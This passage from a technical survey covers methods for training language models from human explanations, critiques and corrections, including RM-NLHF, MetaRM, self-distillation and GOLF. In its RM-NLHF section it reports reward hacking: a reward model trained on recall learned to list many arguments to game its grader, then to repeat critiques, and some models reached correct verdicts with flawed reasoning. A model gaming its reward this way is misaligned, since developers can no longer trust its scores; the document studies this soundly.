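Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, did without a reward model and taught the policy to reproduce explanations. They showed a language model two answers, told it which one the dataset marked as better, and asked it why. The resulting rationales are a machine's guesses at what made that answer better. Training then added one term to the loss of DPO (direct preference optimisation):

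loss = DPO loss − γ · log π(rationale | prompt, preferred answer, rejected answer)

The second term is small when the policy gives the rationale a high probability, and γ sets its weight. On one dataset, plain DPO needed about 9,000 pairs of answers to beat the starting model 60 per cent of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. With rationales, it needed only 3,000. The 7B model being trained wrote the rationales itself, so the improvement can't be due to a stronger teacher. The answers also became much shorter, averaging 364 characters instead of 2,021, and conciseness was often mentioned in the rationales.

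As a check, Just and colleagues shuffled the rationales so that each explained the wrong pair. A model trained on these won less than 1 per cent of comparisons against the model trained on the originals. Irrelevant text therefore does great harm, but this doesn't explain how relevant text helps, because training a chatbot to give explanations that don't fit the question would probably damage it whatever role rationales normally play. The researchers also prove a bound under which informative rationales reduce the data a model needs, but it applies to a model that reads the rationale before predicting the preference. Their own method trains the model to write the rationale, and as with the robot's reason head, nothing forces the preference to depend on it.

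### Copying what people wrote

In both of these methods, machines wrote all the explanations. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) instead used explanations written by people. They released *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which they believed was the first open general-purpose preference dataset to include such explanations. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce an annotator's explanation and then state which answer was better. They also trained it to state only the verdict, and trained conventional reward models on the same comparisons.

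| What the model learned to produce | RewardBench overall (%) | Chat-Hard (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanation, then verdict | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Verdict only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| Score (standard Bradley-Terry) | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |

The best-scoring model, which was also trained on helpfulness ratings, reached 94.1. Adding the explanations made the model worse overall, mostly in mathematics and code, but raised its score by about two points on Chat-Hard, which tests whether a reward model can distinguish a great answer from a good one. Chat-Hard was the category closest to the annotators' own task.

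The NVIDIA researchers suspect that a model finds better reasons for its verdicts on its own than it gets from human explanations. They also caution that their data covered only about 6,600 tasks and that the explanations had no fixed format. The training method may also be a cause, because training the model to copy the explanations penalises it for every word that differs from the annotator's, and most of those words have little to do with which answer is better.

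### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

Later generative reward models write their own critique rather than copying a person's wording, then give a verdict. Reinforcement learning rewards them when the verdict matches the person's choice. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained both a generative and a conventional reward model on all the comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a larger dataset from NVIDIA. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark than RewardBench, the generative model scored 82.7 per cent and the conventional one 78.5.

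That gain came from mathematics, where accuracy rose from 83 to 91 per cent, and code, where it rose from 66 to 75. On pairs where the worse answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, accuracy barely changed (about 72 and 71 per cent). Writing a critique first seems to help when a reward model can work out the right answer, but here it did not stop length and formatting from misleading the model. The gain in mathematics may also partly reflect the choice of base model, since the researchers built the generative reward model on a reasoning model and the conventional one on an ordinary chat model. A generative verdict also takes over 100 times as much computation as a conventional one.

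*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) attributes the problem to how these models learn. A comparison has only two possible verdicts, so a reward model can guess the right one and receive the full reward regardless of the quality of its critique. A mathematics problem has so many possible answers that a correct one is good evidence of correct working.

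They compared critiques from several models with human ones to measure how often a correct verdict came with a flawed critique. This happened with 26 per cent of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44 per cent from RM-R1, a 7B generative reward model. On mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid working were very rare.

Guessing could account for numbers of this size. Suppose a reward model finds a sound critique for a share s of pairs, always judges those pairs correctly, and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is (1 + s)/2, and the share of its correct verdicts that have unsound critiques is (1 − s)/(1 + s). If 26 per cent of correct verdicts have unsound critiques, s is 0.59 and accuracy should be 79 per cent. If 44 per cent do, accuracy should be 69 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and RM-R1 had accuracies of 82 and 65 per cent on this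 dataset, which is fairly close for such a crude calculation.

The calculation counts a critique as "flawed" if another language model found too little overlap between it and the human critique. A critique could therefore count as flawed even if it identified a real fault that the annotator hadn't mentioned, so the true rates may be lower.

### Grading a critique against a person's

Alibaba's RM-NLHF gives the reward model extra reward when its critique makes the same points as a person's. The human critiques come from HelpSteer3, a dataset annotated by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge answers to science questions, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge non-English answers. Three to five of them independently compared each pair of answers, rated how much better the preferred one was,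 and explained their choice in 10 to 50 words. They could search the internet but not use language models.

NVIDIA then kept the three ratings that agreed most closely for each pair and dropped the pair if those ratings were more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3. This filtering accounts for much of the dataset's high agreement. In HelpSteer2, where NVIDIA reports agreement before and after, similar steps raised it from 0.49 to 0.88 (1 is perfect). RM-NLHF therefore learns from cases where people mostly agree, which may be the cases where a single human text is a fair standard.

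Wang and colleagues call the human texts critiques, but by the definitions used here they appear to be reasons, because each one explains a choice between two answers. If both summaries of the hospital letter get the dose wrong, an annotator explaining why A is better than B has no need to mention the error, and training a reward model to match such explanations doesn't reward it for mentioning the error either.

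To grade a critique, a language model (GPT-5 mini) goes through these steps:

1. It checks whether the generated critique keeps repeating one point. If so, the score is 0.
2. It counts the key arguments in the human text, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice alone. If the person identified a fatal error, only that error counts.
3. It counts the key arguments in the generated critique.
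4. It counts the matches. Two arguments match if they make the same point about the same answer.

Precision is the share of generated arguments that match, and recall is the share of human arguments that the critique found. The similarity score, known as F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A critique passes if its score is above 0.5. Suppose the nurse preferred summary A because it tells the patient to stop the aspirin. A critique that gives this argument and one other has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.67 and passes. If it gives this argument and two others, its precision falls to a third and it scores exactly 0.5, so it fails.

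The scoring is this strict because looser versions caused problems in training. When the researchers first used recall alone, the reward model learned to list as many arguments as it could in case one matched. Its training reward rose, but its benchmark results fell. After they switched to F1, the model began repeating the same critique during long training runs, so they added the check for repetition.

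The full reward combines the critique with the verdict:

- −1 if the output is not in the required format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right and the critique fails
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the critique passes

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bonus. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the critique looks, because Wang and colleagues found that wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. A high similarity score in such a case is probably a mistake by the grader.

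The reward model makes several attempts at each pair, and the training algorithm, GRPO, compares them. It calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. The following numbers are for four attempts at the hospital summaries with a bonus of 0.5.

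| Verdict and main argument | Reward, verdict only | Advantage | Reward with critique bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, because it mentions the aspirin | 1 | 0.58 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| A, because it is more detailed | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.23 |
| A, because it is better organised | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.23 |
| B, because it is friendlier | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.61 |

When the reward depends only on the verdict, training reinforces the argument about detail as strongly as the argument about aspirin. With the bonus, it reinforces the aspirin argument five times as strongly as the other two.

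The bonus matters even more when every verdict is right. With a verdict-only reward, all four attempts earn 1, so the model learns nothing from that pair. If only the first attempt's critique passes, the rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 1, and the advantages are 1.73 for that attempt and −0.58 for each of the others. Any other positive bonus would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the bonus's size. On easy pairs, then, choosing a smaller λ doesn't reduce the effect of the grader or its mistakes on training.

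### Data without human critiques

Most preference datasets contain no written explanations. Of the roughly 164,000 pairs in the main RM-NLHF run, only 36,255 had human text. For the rest, Wang and colleagues trained a second model, MetaRM, to estimate what the reward would have been. MetaRM takes the prompt, both answers and the generated critique, and outputs one number. They trained it on the pairs with human text, minimising the squared error between its output and the calculated reward.

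On a pair without human text, a wrong verdict still earns 0. A right one earns

1 + max(0, estimate − 1)

so an estimate of 1.3 gives a reward of 1.3, and an estimate of 0.8 gives a reward of 1. MetaRM can therefore add to the reward for a right verdict but can't take anything away.

The reward model's critiques change during training, and a MetaRM trained only on the early ones becomes less accurate. The researchers therefore update MetaRM at every step with new critiques of the pairs that have human text, before it scores the others.

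A test of MetaRM used HelpSteer3 with the human critiques hidden in half of the dataset. MetaRM with continual updates did about as well as training with the human critiques throughout. Giving the critique bonus on the half with critiques and rewarding only the verdict on the other half did worse than ignoring the critiques entirely. A developer who collects critiques for part of a dataset and only adds a bonus there could therefore end up with a worse reward model than one trained without them.

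| Reward on the half without human text | Average score, Qwen 7B | Average score, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.535 | 0.617 |
| Verdict and MetaRM, trained once | 0.549 | 0.627 |
| Verdict and MetaRM, updated at each step | 0.555 | 0.636 |
| MetaRM alone | 0.558 | 0.614 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to conflicting reward signals, but that can't be the whole explanation. GRPO compares only attempts at the same pair, so a bonus on one pair doesn't lower the advantage of attempts at another. The last row of the table shows the risk of relying on a learned grader. Without the check on the verdict, MetaRM gave the best result with one starting model and the worst with the other.

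### How much the human text helped

The cleanest test of RM-NLHF compares two 7B reward models trained on the same data with the same settings, one with the critique reward and one without. RM-NLHF reports that the average over seven benchmarks rose from 0.616 to 0.648. However, the seven scores printed for the better model average 0.634, so the gain seems to be about 0.019, not 0.032. All seven scores rose, by between 0.4 and 3.2 percentage points. The rule that wrong verdicts get no reward also looks less important after the correction. Without it the average was 0.628, so it adds about 0.006.

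Three conventional scoring models of similar size (8B) still did better, with averages from 0.657 to 0.687 on the same benchmarks, though they were trained on different data. The approach looks stronger at larger sizes. A 32B model trained with RM-NLHF reached 0.730, above a 70B scoring model (0.718) but below GPT-5 used as an LLM judge (0.746).

The researchers also trained a 7B policy with each of the two reward models and had LLM judges compare the answers. The policy trained with the critique reward won 52 per cent of the comparisons, lost 39 per cent and tied the rest. Its answers were also shorter, so it didn't win by writing more.

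The size of that advantage depends on the judge. It was 23 percentage points with Gemini 3 Pro and 17 with GPT-5.1, but less than 6 with Qwen3 Max or Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.1 may not be an independent judge, since a model from the same developer graded the critiques during training. If the two models favor the same arguments, a policy could score well with GPT-5.1 without appealing to people. Ruling this out would require human judges.

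Tests on code and mathematics avoid this problem because a program can check the answers. The researchers had a policy write eight solutions to each problem and used the reward models to pick one. On a set of programming problems, the model trained with the critique reward picked a working program 86 per cent of the time. The verdict-only model did so 75 per cent of the time, slightly worse than the policy's 77 per cent without selection. On mathematics the gap between the two models was only 1.6 points, 67.6 against 66.0 per cent. These are the most trustworthy results for RM-NLHF, but developers need human feedback least on tasks where a program can check the answers.

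The evidence for the grader's accuracy is thin. The researchers marked 49 generated critiques as correct or incorrect by hand and checked how often each grading method agreed with their marks. GPT-5 mini agreed on 42 when it compared the critique with the human text. With so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 73 to 93 per cent. The researchers also chose the grading method by its results on those same 49 cases, which tends to make the chosen method look better than it is.

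The same small test gives the most direct evidence that the human text carries information. When GPT-5 mini assessed critiques without seeing the human text, it agreed with the researchers on 24 of the 49, which is about chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, agreed on 36 without the human text and 45 with it. Better language models seem to need the human text less, so its value as a standard may shrink as they improve. The text also comes from a narrow source for now, and Wang and colleagues caution that what HelpSteer3's annotators found decisive may not be decisive for people in other regions or cultures.

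### Criteria written in advance

People can also write down what matters before they see any answers. Such a list of criteria is often called a rubric. In the version that Wang and colleagues describe, the reward model reads the criteria as part of its input and scores each answer on every one of them. A person sets the weights:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · (rₖ(A) − rₖ(B)) )

Here rₖ is the score on criterion k and wₖ is its weight. For the hospital letter, the criteria could be a correct dose (weight 3), the aspirin warning (2) and a friendly tone (1). Summary A scores 1 on the aspirin warning and 0 on the other criteria, so its weighted total is 2. Summary B scores 1 on tone and 0 on the others, so its total is 1. The predicted preference for A is therefore σ(2 − 1), or 0.73.

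Unlike the nurse's comparison and reason, the rubric shows how much friendliness would make up for a missing warning and gives both summaries 0 for the dose. A policy trained on these scores could therefore earn 3 more points by getting the dose right.

Wang and colleagues accept that this protects against spurious features, but they argue that it works only where people can name the criteria beforehand, as in checking facts or writing database queries. In open conversation and role-play, they say, the criteria that matter change from prompt to prompt, so fixed weights will be wrong for many prompts. Their argument is theoretical, not experimental, and applies most strongly to a single rubric for all prompts. A hospital could reasonably write a single rubric for its letters, because every letter has to get the dose right.

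## Corrections, and combining several kinds of feedback

A rubric can show that the dose in summary A is wrong, but only a correction gives the right dose. Developers can train on a correction in several ways, based on different assumptions about the person who made it. Suppose the nurse changes "once a day" to "twice a day" and leaves the rest of the summary unchanged.

The simplest way to use a correction is to train the policy to reproduce the corrected summary. This treats every word as right, including the ones the nurse didn't change. If a nurse in a hurry fixes the dose but leaves a confusing opening, the policy learns the confusing opening too.

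The developer can instead train the reward model to score the corrected summary above the original, which assumes only that the change was an improvement. Both versions have the same opening, so this method doesn't assume that the nurse approved of the opening.

A correction can also be an instruction, which the chatbot reads before it tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, training makes the chatbot more likely to give that answer on its first attempt. The nurse doesn't have to approve the rest of the text, but something else, such as a program or a reward model, has to check whether the answer is good.

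Many corrections come from people who aren't trying to teach the model. Someone who edits a chatbot's draft email before sending it produces both an original and a corrected version. The text they leave unchanged is weak evidence of approval, because people stop editing once a draft is good enough to send. Some edits add facts the chatbot could not have known, such as a meeting that moved that morning, and training on those edits would treat the missing facts as a fault in the draft.

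### Imitating improved answers

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, used imitation to teach GPT-3 to summarise Reddit posts. Their annotators wrote remarks instead of editing the text, and a model turned each remark into a corrected version:

1. A version of GPT-3 that follows instructions summarises a post.
2. An annotator describes the summary's most important shortcoming, in any form they like.
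3. The same model reads the post, the summary and the remark, and writes five new versions.
4. The model estimates how well each version incorporates the remark, and the researchers keep the best.
5. Training teaches the original GPT-3 to produce that version from the post alone.

People wrote remarks on 5,000 summaries. Human evaluators then compared the trained model's summaries with ones that annotators had written.

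| Source of the summaries | Preferred to a human-written summary (%) |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following GPT-3 | 22.5 |
| GPT-3 trained on that model's first summaries | 27.3 |
| GPT-3 trained on human-written summaries | 28.9 |
| GPT-3 trained on the improved versions | 31.3 |
| The same, with a reward model choosing the best of 64 | 50.8 |

Training GPT-3 on the first summaries, which involved no feedback, produced more than half of the rise from 22.5 to 31.3 per cent. The 31.3 per cent result's lead over training on human-written summaries is about as large as its standard error, so it could be chance. The big gain came from using a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons to pick the best of 64 outputs. This beat every form of imitation, even when the outputs came from the instruction-following GPT-3. The 50.8 per cent figure comes from a separate evaluation, and the method requires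 generating 64 summaries for each one delivered.

The remarks improved the new versions. Evaluators preferred these to the first summaries 59 per cent of the time when the model was only asked to improve its work, 64 per cent when it was also given the remark, and 69 per cent when it chose the best of five. But the chosen versions dealt with the annotator's main point only 57 per cent of the time. In the other cases, GPT-3 was learning to imitate a summary that still had the fault the annotator had pointed out.

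The method also needed a very large model. In a test where models had to delete particular offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38 per cent of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter version did so 8 per cent of the time. Because models have improved since then, the main experiments of 2026 train models with 8 billion parameters.

### Training the first attempt on the second

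The model in Scheurer and colleagues' method checks whether a new version follows the remark, but nothing checks whether the remark was right. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, added a reward for the second attempt. Each round of their training has four steps:

1. The policy answers a prompt and receives a reward.
2. A feedback provider writes a critique, which may suggest a fix.
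3. The policy reads the prompt, its first answer and the critique, and answers again.
4. The second answer receives a reward, judged against the original prompt.

A language model, Qwen3-235B, wrote all of the critiques. It is nearly 30 times as large as the Llama model that Song and colleagues trained.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers teaches the policy to use critiques, but that doesn't help a user who wants the right answer the first time and has no critique to offer. Song and colleagues therefore tried two ways of carrying the benefit over to the first answer.

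In self-distillation, the policy learns from its own second answers as if it had given them without help. If x₀ is the prompt and y₁ is the second answer, training increases

A · log π(y₁ | x₀), where A = reward of y₁ − average reward of the first answers

The critique doesn't appear in this formula, so the policy has to make y₁ more probable from the prompt alone.

Suppose four first answers to a puzzle all fail, and critiques lead to four correct second answers. Subtracting the average reward of the first answers, which is 0, gives each second answer an advantage A of 1, so the policy learns from all of them. GRPO would usually subtract the average of the second answers, which is 1, so every advantage would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing even though the critiques worked. This would happen often with a good feedback provider. If second answers succeed 95 per cent of the time and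 the policy makes eight attempts per prompt, all eight succeed on 66 per cent of prompts.

The policy produced y₁ after reading the critique and might almost never have produced it otherwise, which complicates training. The standard remedy multiplies each update by π(y₁ | x₀) / π(y₁ | x₁), where x₁ is the prompt with the first answer and critique added. For a long answer, this ratio is the product of hundreds of ratios, one for each token (a word or part of a word). If each of 500 tokens is just 1 per cent less probable without the critique, the product is 0.007. Other answers get enormous ratios, and training becomes unstable. Song and colleagues dropped the ratio, which introduced some bias but worked better in their tests than keeping the ratio or limiting its size.

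Their other method, feedback modelling, trains the policy to predict the critique:

objective = expected reward over both answers − λ · (−log probability of the critique)

where λ sets the weight of the prediction. Its main attraction is that the policy learns something from failed answers. On one of the puzzles, the untrained model succeeded once in a thousand attempts, so learning from the reward alone would mean waiting for about a thousand attempts to see one success. Every one of those failures comes with a critique. Song and colleagues support this with a mathematical analysis, but it assumes a much simplified model that learns from a fixed set of answers.

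The table shows the quality of first answers, without any critique, after training. Puzzle and mathematics scores are the share of correct answers, and story scores run from 1 to 10.

| Task | Before training | Reward only, one answer | Reward only, two answers | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
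| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500, first training set | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500, second training set | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The policy in the "two answers" column read critiques during training but was rewarded only for its answers. On two of the puzzles, this was no better than training on single answers, and both new methods more than doubled the success rate. On Binary Matrix, however, the policy carried nearly all of the benefit over to its first answers without either method. The gains in mathematics are much smaller, between 2 and 8 points over training on single answers.

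To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did much worse, so the policy was learning from the content. But a far stronger model wrote the critiques, and some of the improvement may come from its puzzle-solving ability passing to the smaller model. An experiment with human critics, or with a critic no stronger than the policy, would separate that transfer from the effect of the critiques themselves.

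### Pooling the failures

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces GOLF, a method meant to help a policy combine what was right in several failed answers. A language model judge scores a group of answers and writes a critique of each one. The policy then reads all the failed answers with their critiques and writes a group of new answers. If every original answer failed and a new one earns the full reward, GOLF replaces one of the failures with the new answer before updating the policy.

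With eight failures, every reward is 0 and so is every advantage. After the swap, the average reward is 0.125, so the successful answer has an advantage of 0.875 and the other seven have −0.125. (GOLF doesn't divide by the standard deviation.) Self-distillation learns from second answers whether they succeed or fail, but GOLF swaps one in only when it succeeds and all eight of the policy's first answers failed. GOLF also trains the policy to write better second answers for later swaps.

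Qwen3-235B again wrote the critiques and gave the rewards, but for everyday chatbot requests. On a set of chat and writing benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.2 after training with GOLF, against 40.9 for an earlier method that used critiques of individual answers. The gap was only 2.3 points with Qwen3-8B.

The larger gap, 9.3 points on Llama, depends heavily on a win rate of 69.7 per cent on a test that adjusts for answer length. Without that test, the gap falls to 5.9 points. Elsewhere, Huang and colleagues report that GOLF improved on a baseline score of 43.2 by 12.7 per cent on the same test, which would imply a win rate of about 49 per cent. They also report that GOLF needs 2.2 times fewer training steps than learning from rewards alone. However, the policy writes a second group of answers at each step, so GOLF saves little of the computation used to write answers.

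### Treating all feedback as a choice

These methods use a correction to improve the policy directly. A developer who also has comparisons, ratings and instructions may prefer to learn one reward from all of them. The framework for this comes from Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, who treat each piece of feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options:

P(person chooses c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

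Here r(c) is the reward of the output that option c stands for, and the sum runs over every option c′ that the person had. β measures how reliably people choose the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing it. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

It is difficult to decide what options the nurse was choosing between. Under one hypothesis about the nurse, fixing the dose adds 3 to the reward and a warmer tone adds 1. Under another, the values are reversed. The nurse fixes the dose. A developer could assume that the nurse chose between the original and the corrected summary, or that the nurse had time for one edit and chose between fixing the dose, warming the tone and leaving the summary alone.

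| Assumed options | Probability of the correction if dose matters more | Probability if tone matters more | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original or corrected summary | 0.95 | 0.73 | 1.3 |
| Fix dose, warm tone or leave alone | 0.84 | 0.11 | 7.4 |

With the longer list, the correction is much stronger evidence about what the nurse values, because leaving the tone alone now counts as evidence too. If the nurse never noticed the tone, that extra evidence is misleading. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can assume the wrong set of options when the set is implicit, because nobody observes it, and can then learn a worse reward.

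The same formula applies to instructions. An instruction stands for all the outputs that comply with it, and its reward is the average of their rewards. An empty page would comply with "make it shorter", but a person who wanted no summary would have said so. Comparing the instruction with others the person could have given makes it improbable that they wanted an empty page.

To combine several pieces of feedback, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities, with a separate β for each. This is valid if the pieces are independent once the reward is known. A critique and a correction from the same nurse may not be independent, since both could come from one misreading of the letter. If each favours a hypothesis by 4 to 1, multiplying them gives 16 to 1, even when the second adds no evidence because the nurse has repeated the mistake.

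### Reliability decides the result

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether completeness or brevity matters more in patients' letters, and initially considers both answers equally likely. A nurse prefers the longer of two summaries, then corrects a third by cutting a sentence instead of adding one. The comparison is evidence for completeness, while the correction is evidence for brevity.

| | Completeness | Brevity |
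|---|---|---|
| Probability of the comparison | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Probability of the correction | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Result | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the correction if half are noise | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Result if half are noise | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The first result for completeness is 0.7 × 0.2 divided by (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or 0.37. Now suppose that half of the nurse's corrections are noise, with a cut and an addition equally likely. The probability of a cut under completeness becomes half of 0.2 plus half of 0.5, or 0.35, and the result for completeness rises to 0.56. The nurse gave the same feedback in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed reliability. Completeness becomes the more likely explanation once noise accounts for more than a third of corrections.

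A developer can estimate people's reliability, β, instead of assuming it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) told simulated people the reward, collected their feedback, and found the β that made this feedback most probable. Estimating β from twenty responses of each type let them learn new rewards about as well as using the true β. Setting β to 1 by default did much worse when the simulated people were unreliable. They report that estimating β also helped with real people, whose errors need not follow the formula.

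If the true β is unknown, it is safer to guess low, because assuming a high β can make the true reward look almost impossible when a person makes a mistake. For example, if they pick an option worth 1 less than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most e⁻¹ (0.37) with β = 1, and at most e⁻⁵ (0.007) with β = 5. If they always choose the best option, the true reward fits their choices at least as well as any other reward, whatever β the developer assumes.

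Reliability also affects which kind of feedback to ask for. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations, in which a person shows the whole task done well, were most informative at the start, while comparisons were better for later refinement. But Ghosal and colleagues found that when people were very unreliable, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations, even when β was the same for both.

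Calibrating a nurse would be harder than calibrating a simulated person, because nobody has a formula for a good hospital letter. A developer could plant known errors in summaries and count how many the nurse corrects. This would measure how well the nurse notices errors of that kind, but not how well they judge tone or length.

### Adding up losses

Most developers use something simpler, a weighted sum:

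loss = comparison loss + λ · correction loss

Nayak and colleagues did this when they gave their reason loss a weight of 0.2, and feedback modelling does it with critiques. The sum is closely related to reward-rational choice, because the negative logarithm of a product of probabilities is a sum of losses. In the hospital example, completeness ends at 0.37 with λ = 1, as before, and at 0.54 with λ = 0.5. So a weight acts as an assumption about reliability, even if the developer chose it only because it gave good results. It is harder to interpret than β, though, because the best λ also depends on the amount of each kind of feedback and the scale of each loss.

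*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* reports the broadest experiment on mixing feedback, covering six kinds in ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots. The researchers generated 10,000 pieces of each kind from the known reward. To make a correction, they restarted the robot from the same position under an expert policy and kept the new behaviour only if it earned more reward than the original. They then trained a separate reward model on each kind, using the squared error between predicted and given values for ratings and descriptions, and the comparison loss for the rest.

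Comparisons had no general advantage. Descriptions, which assign a value to a group of similar situations, usually produced the best policies and still worked well when the researchers added noise. This probably overstates how useful descriptions are, because each one was the average true reward of a group of situations, and no person could give 10,000 of those. Corrections produced rewards that correlated less with the true one, but this correlation was a poor predictor of how well the policy would do. In one environment, policies came close to the expert's performance despite a poorly correlated reward, and in another they did badly despite a highly correlated one.

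Combining the six kinds of feedback gave uneven results. The researchers averaged the scores of all six reward models, and also tried giving more weight to models whose scores were more certain. For a running robot called HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback. For Walker2d, it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes did worse. Preliminary tests suggested that a few well-chosen kinds work better than all six.

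Weighting by certainty can also favor mistaken feedback, a limitation this experiment could not reveal. The researchers measured certainty by how closely several versions of a reward model agreed. If nurses consistently make the same mistake, every version will learn it, so the versions will agree and the mixture will give that feedback a high weight. Estimating β against a known reward could expose the mistake.

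### When the critique is wrong

In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) survey methods that improve models through language. They order the training methods by how much of a critique each one keeps, from the full text to only a preference. Keeping the full text preserves the most information, but they caution that it may also teach a model to follow critiques indiscriminately. If the nurse misread the letter and wrote "the dose should be three times a day", a chatbot that followed every critique would replace one wrong dose with another.

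Scheurer and colleagues' method is very vulnerable to this because it selects the versions that follow the remark most closely, so a better model would reproduce the nurse's mistake more accurately.

Checking the second answer helps guard against bad critiques when a check exists. In self-distillation, a second answer that is wrong because it followed a bad critique earns no reward, and training makes it less probable. GOLF would not swap it in. The policy can also learn to ignore bad critiques if it sees enough of them in training. But for chatbot requests, GOLF takes the critique and the reward from the same judge, so the same mistake by the judge could produce a bad critique and then reward the answer that followed it. Feedback modelling doesn't filter the critiques, and it trains the policy to predict wrong ones as well as right ones.

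Tayal and colleagues favour improving the source of the feedback. They cite several models trained as critics that outperform general-purpose ones, including one that finds more bugs in code. They also call for systems that record where each critique came from, so that a developer can trust some sources more than others. This resembles using a separate β for each source, and it also requires some way to measure how reliable each source is.

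Their more theoretical suggestion is to treat a critic as a noisy oracle, a source that is wrong at most a certain share of the time. Existing mathematics could then bound how much feedback a model needs. But a limit on the overall error rate does little to control where the errors fall. For example, a critic that is wrong about one letter in a hundred could meet a strict limit while being wrong about every child's dose.

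## Human judgements of the model's own explanations

The nurse also objected to the chatbot's explanation, because a dose has to come from the letter. Whether that objection can be used in training depends on the kind of explanation the nurse saw.

An explanation can be a readout, in which a separate procedure measures which inputs drove the model's output, or a justification that the model wrote itself, like the chatbot's remark about what patients usually take. A readout comes from the model's own calculations, so training that changes the readout also has to change what the model relies on, at least near the training examples. A written justification is just more output, so a chatbot can learn to write a better one without changing how it chooses doses.

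### Penalising the wrong inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, worked with classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Their readout was the input gradient, which measures how much the classifier's output would change if an input changed slightly. A person marks the inputs that should not matter, and training penalises the classifier for being sensitive to them. For one example, the loss is

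loss = answer loss + λ₁ · Σ_d ( A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σₖ log ŷₖ )² + λ₂ · Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here x_d is one input, such as a pixel, and A_d is 1 if the person marked it as irrelevant and 0 if not. The classifier gives category k the probability ŷₖ, and its weights are θᵢ. The answer loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the right category. The last term only discourages large weights.

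Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a box can hold toys. One training example is a large red box (size 1, colour 1), the right answer is yes, and a person has marked colour as irrelevant. The classifier works out a score and gives "yes" the probability σ(score). With λ₁ = 1 and no penalty on large weights, three possible rules compare like this:

| Score | Answer loss | Gradient for colour | Penalty | Total loss |
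|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × size | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| size + colour | 0.13 | −0.76 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 2 × colour | 0.13 | −1.52 | 2.32 | 2.45 |

As with the earlier comparisons of boxes, the answer loss can't distinguish between the rules, but the penalty can, even without a blue box in the training data.

Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They added a grey patch to a corner of each image, and its shade indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. A network that scored 96 per cent on ordinary digits fell to 55 per cent on these. The researchers knew the patches were irrelevant because they had added them, and when they marked them as such, accuracy recovered to its level on ordinary digits.

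In an experiment on small coloured images, only 50 marked examples, or 0.2 per cent of the data, were enough to switch the classifier from one rule to another, provided that every training batch included marked examples. λ₁ is harder to choose, because developers usually pick such settings by accuracy on held-out data, which here may contain the same spurious feature. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the answer loss are about the same size.

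### Correcting the model during training

A person can only mark an input as irrelevant if they suspect that the model uses it. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, deal with this by showing people the readout while the model is still learning. They call the general approach explanatory interactive learning. Their algorithm, CAIPI, works like this:

1. Fit a classifier to the labelled examples.
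2. Pick an unlabelled example that would be informative, often one that the classifier is unsure about.
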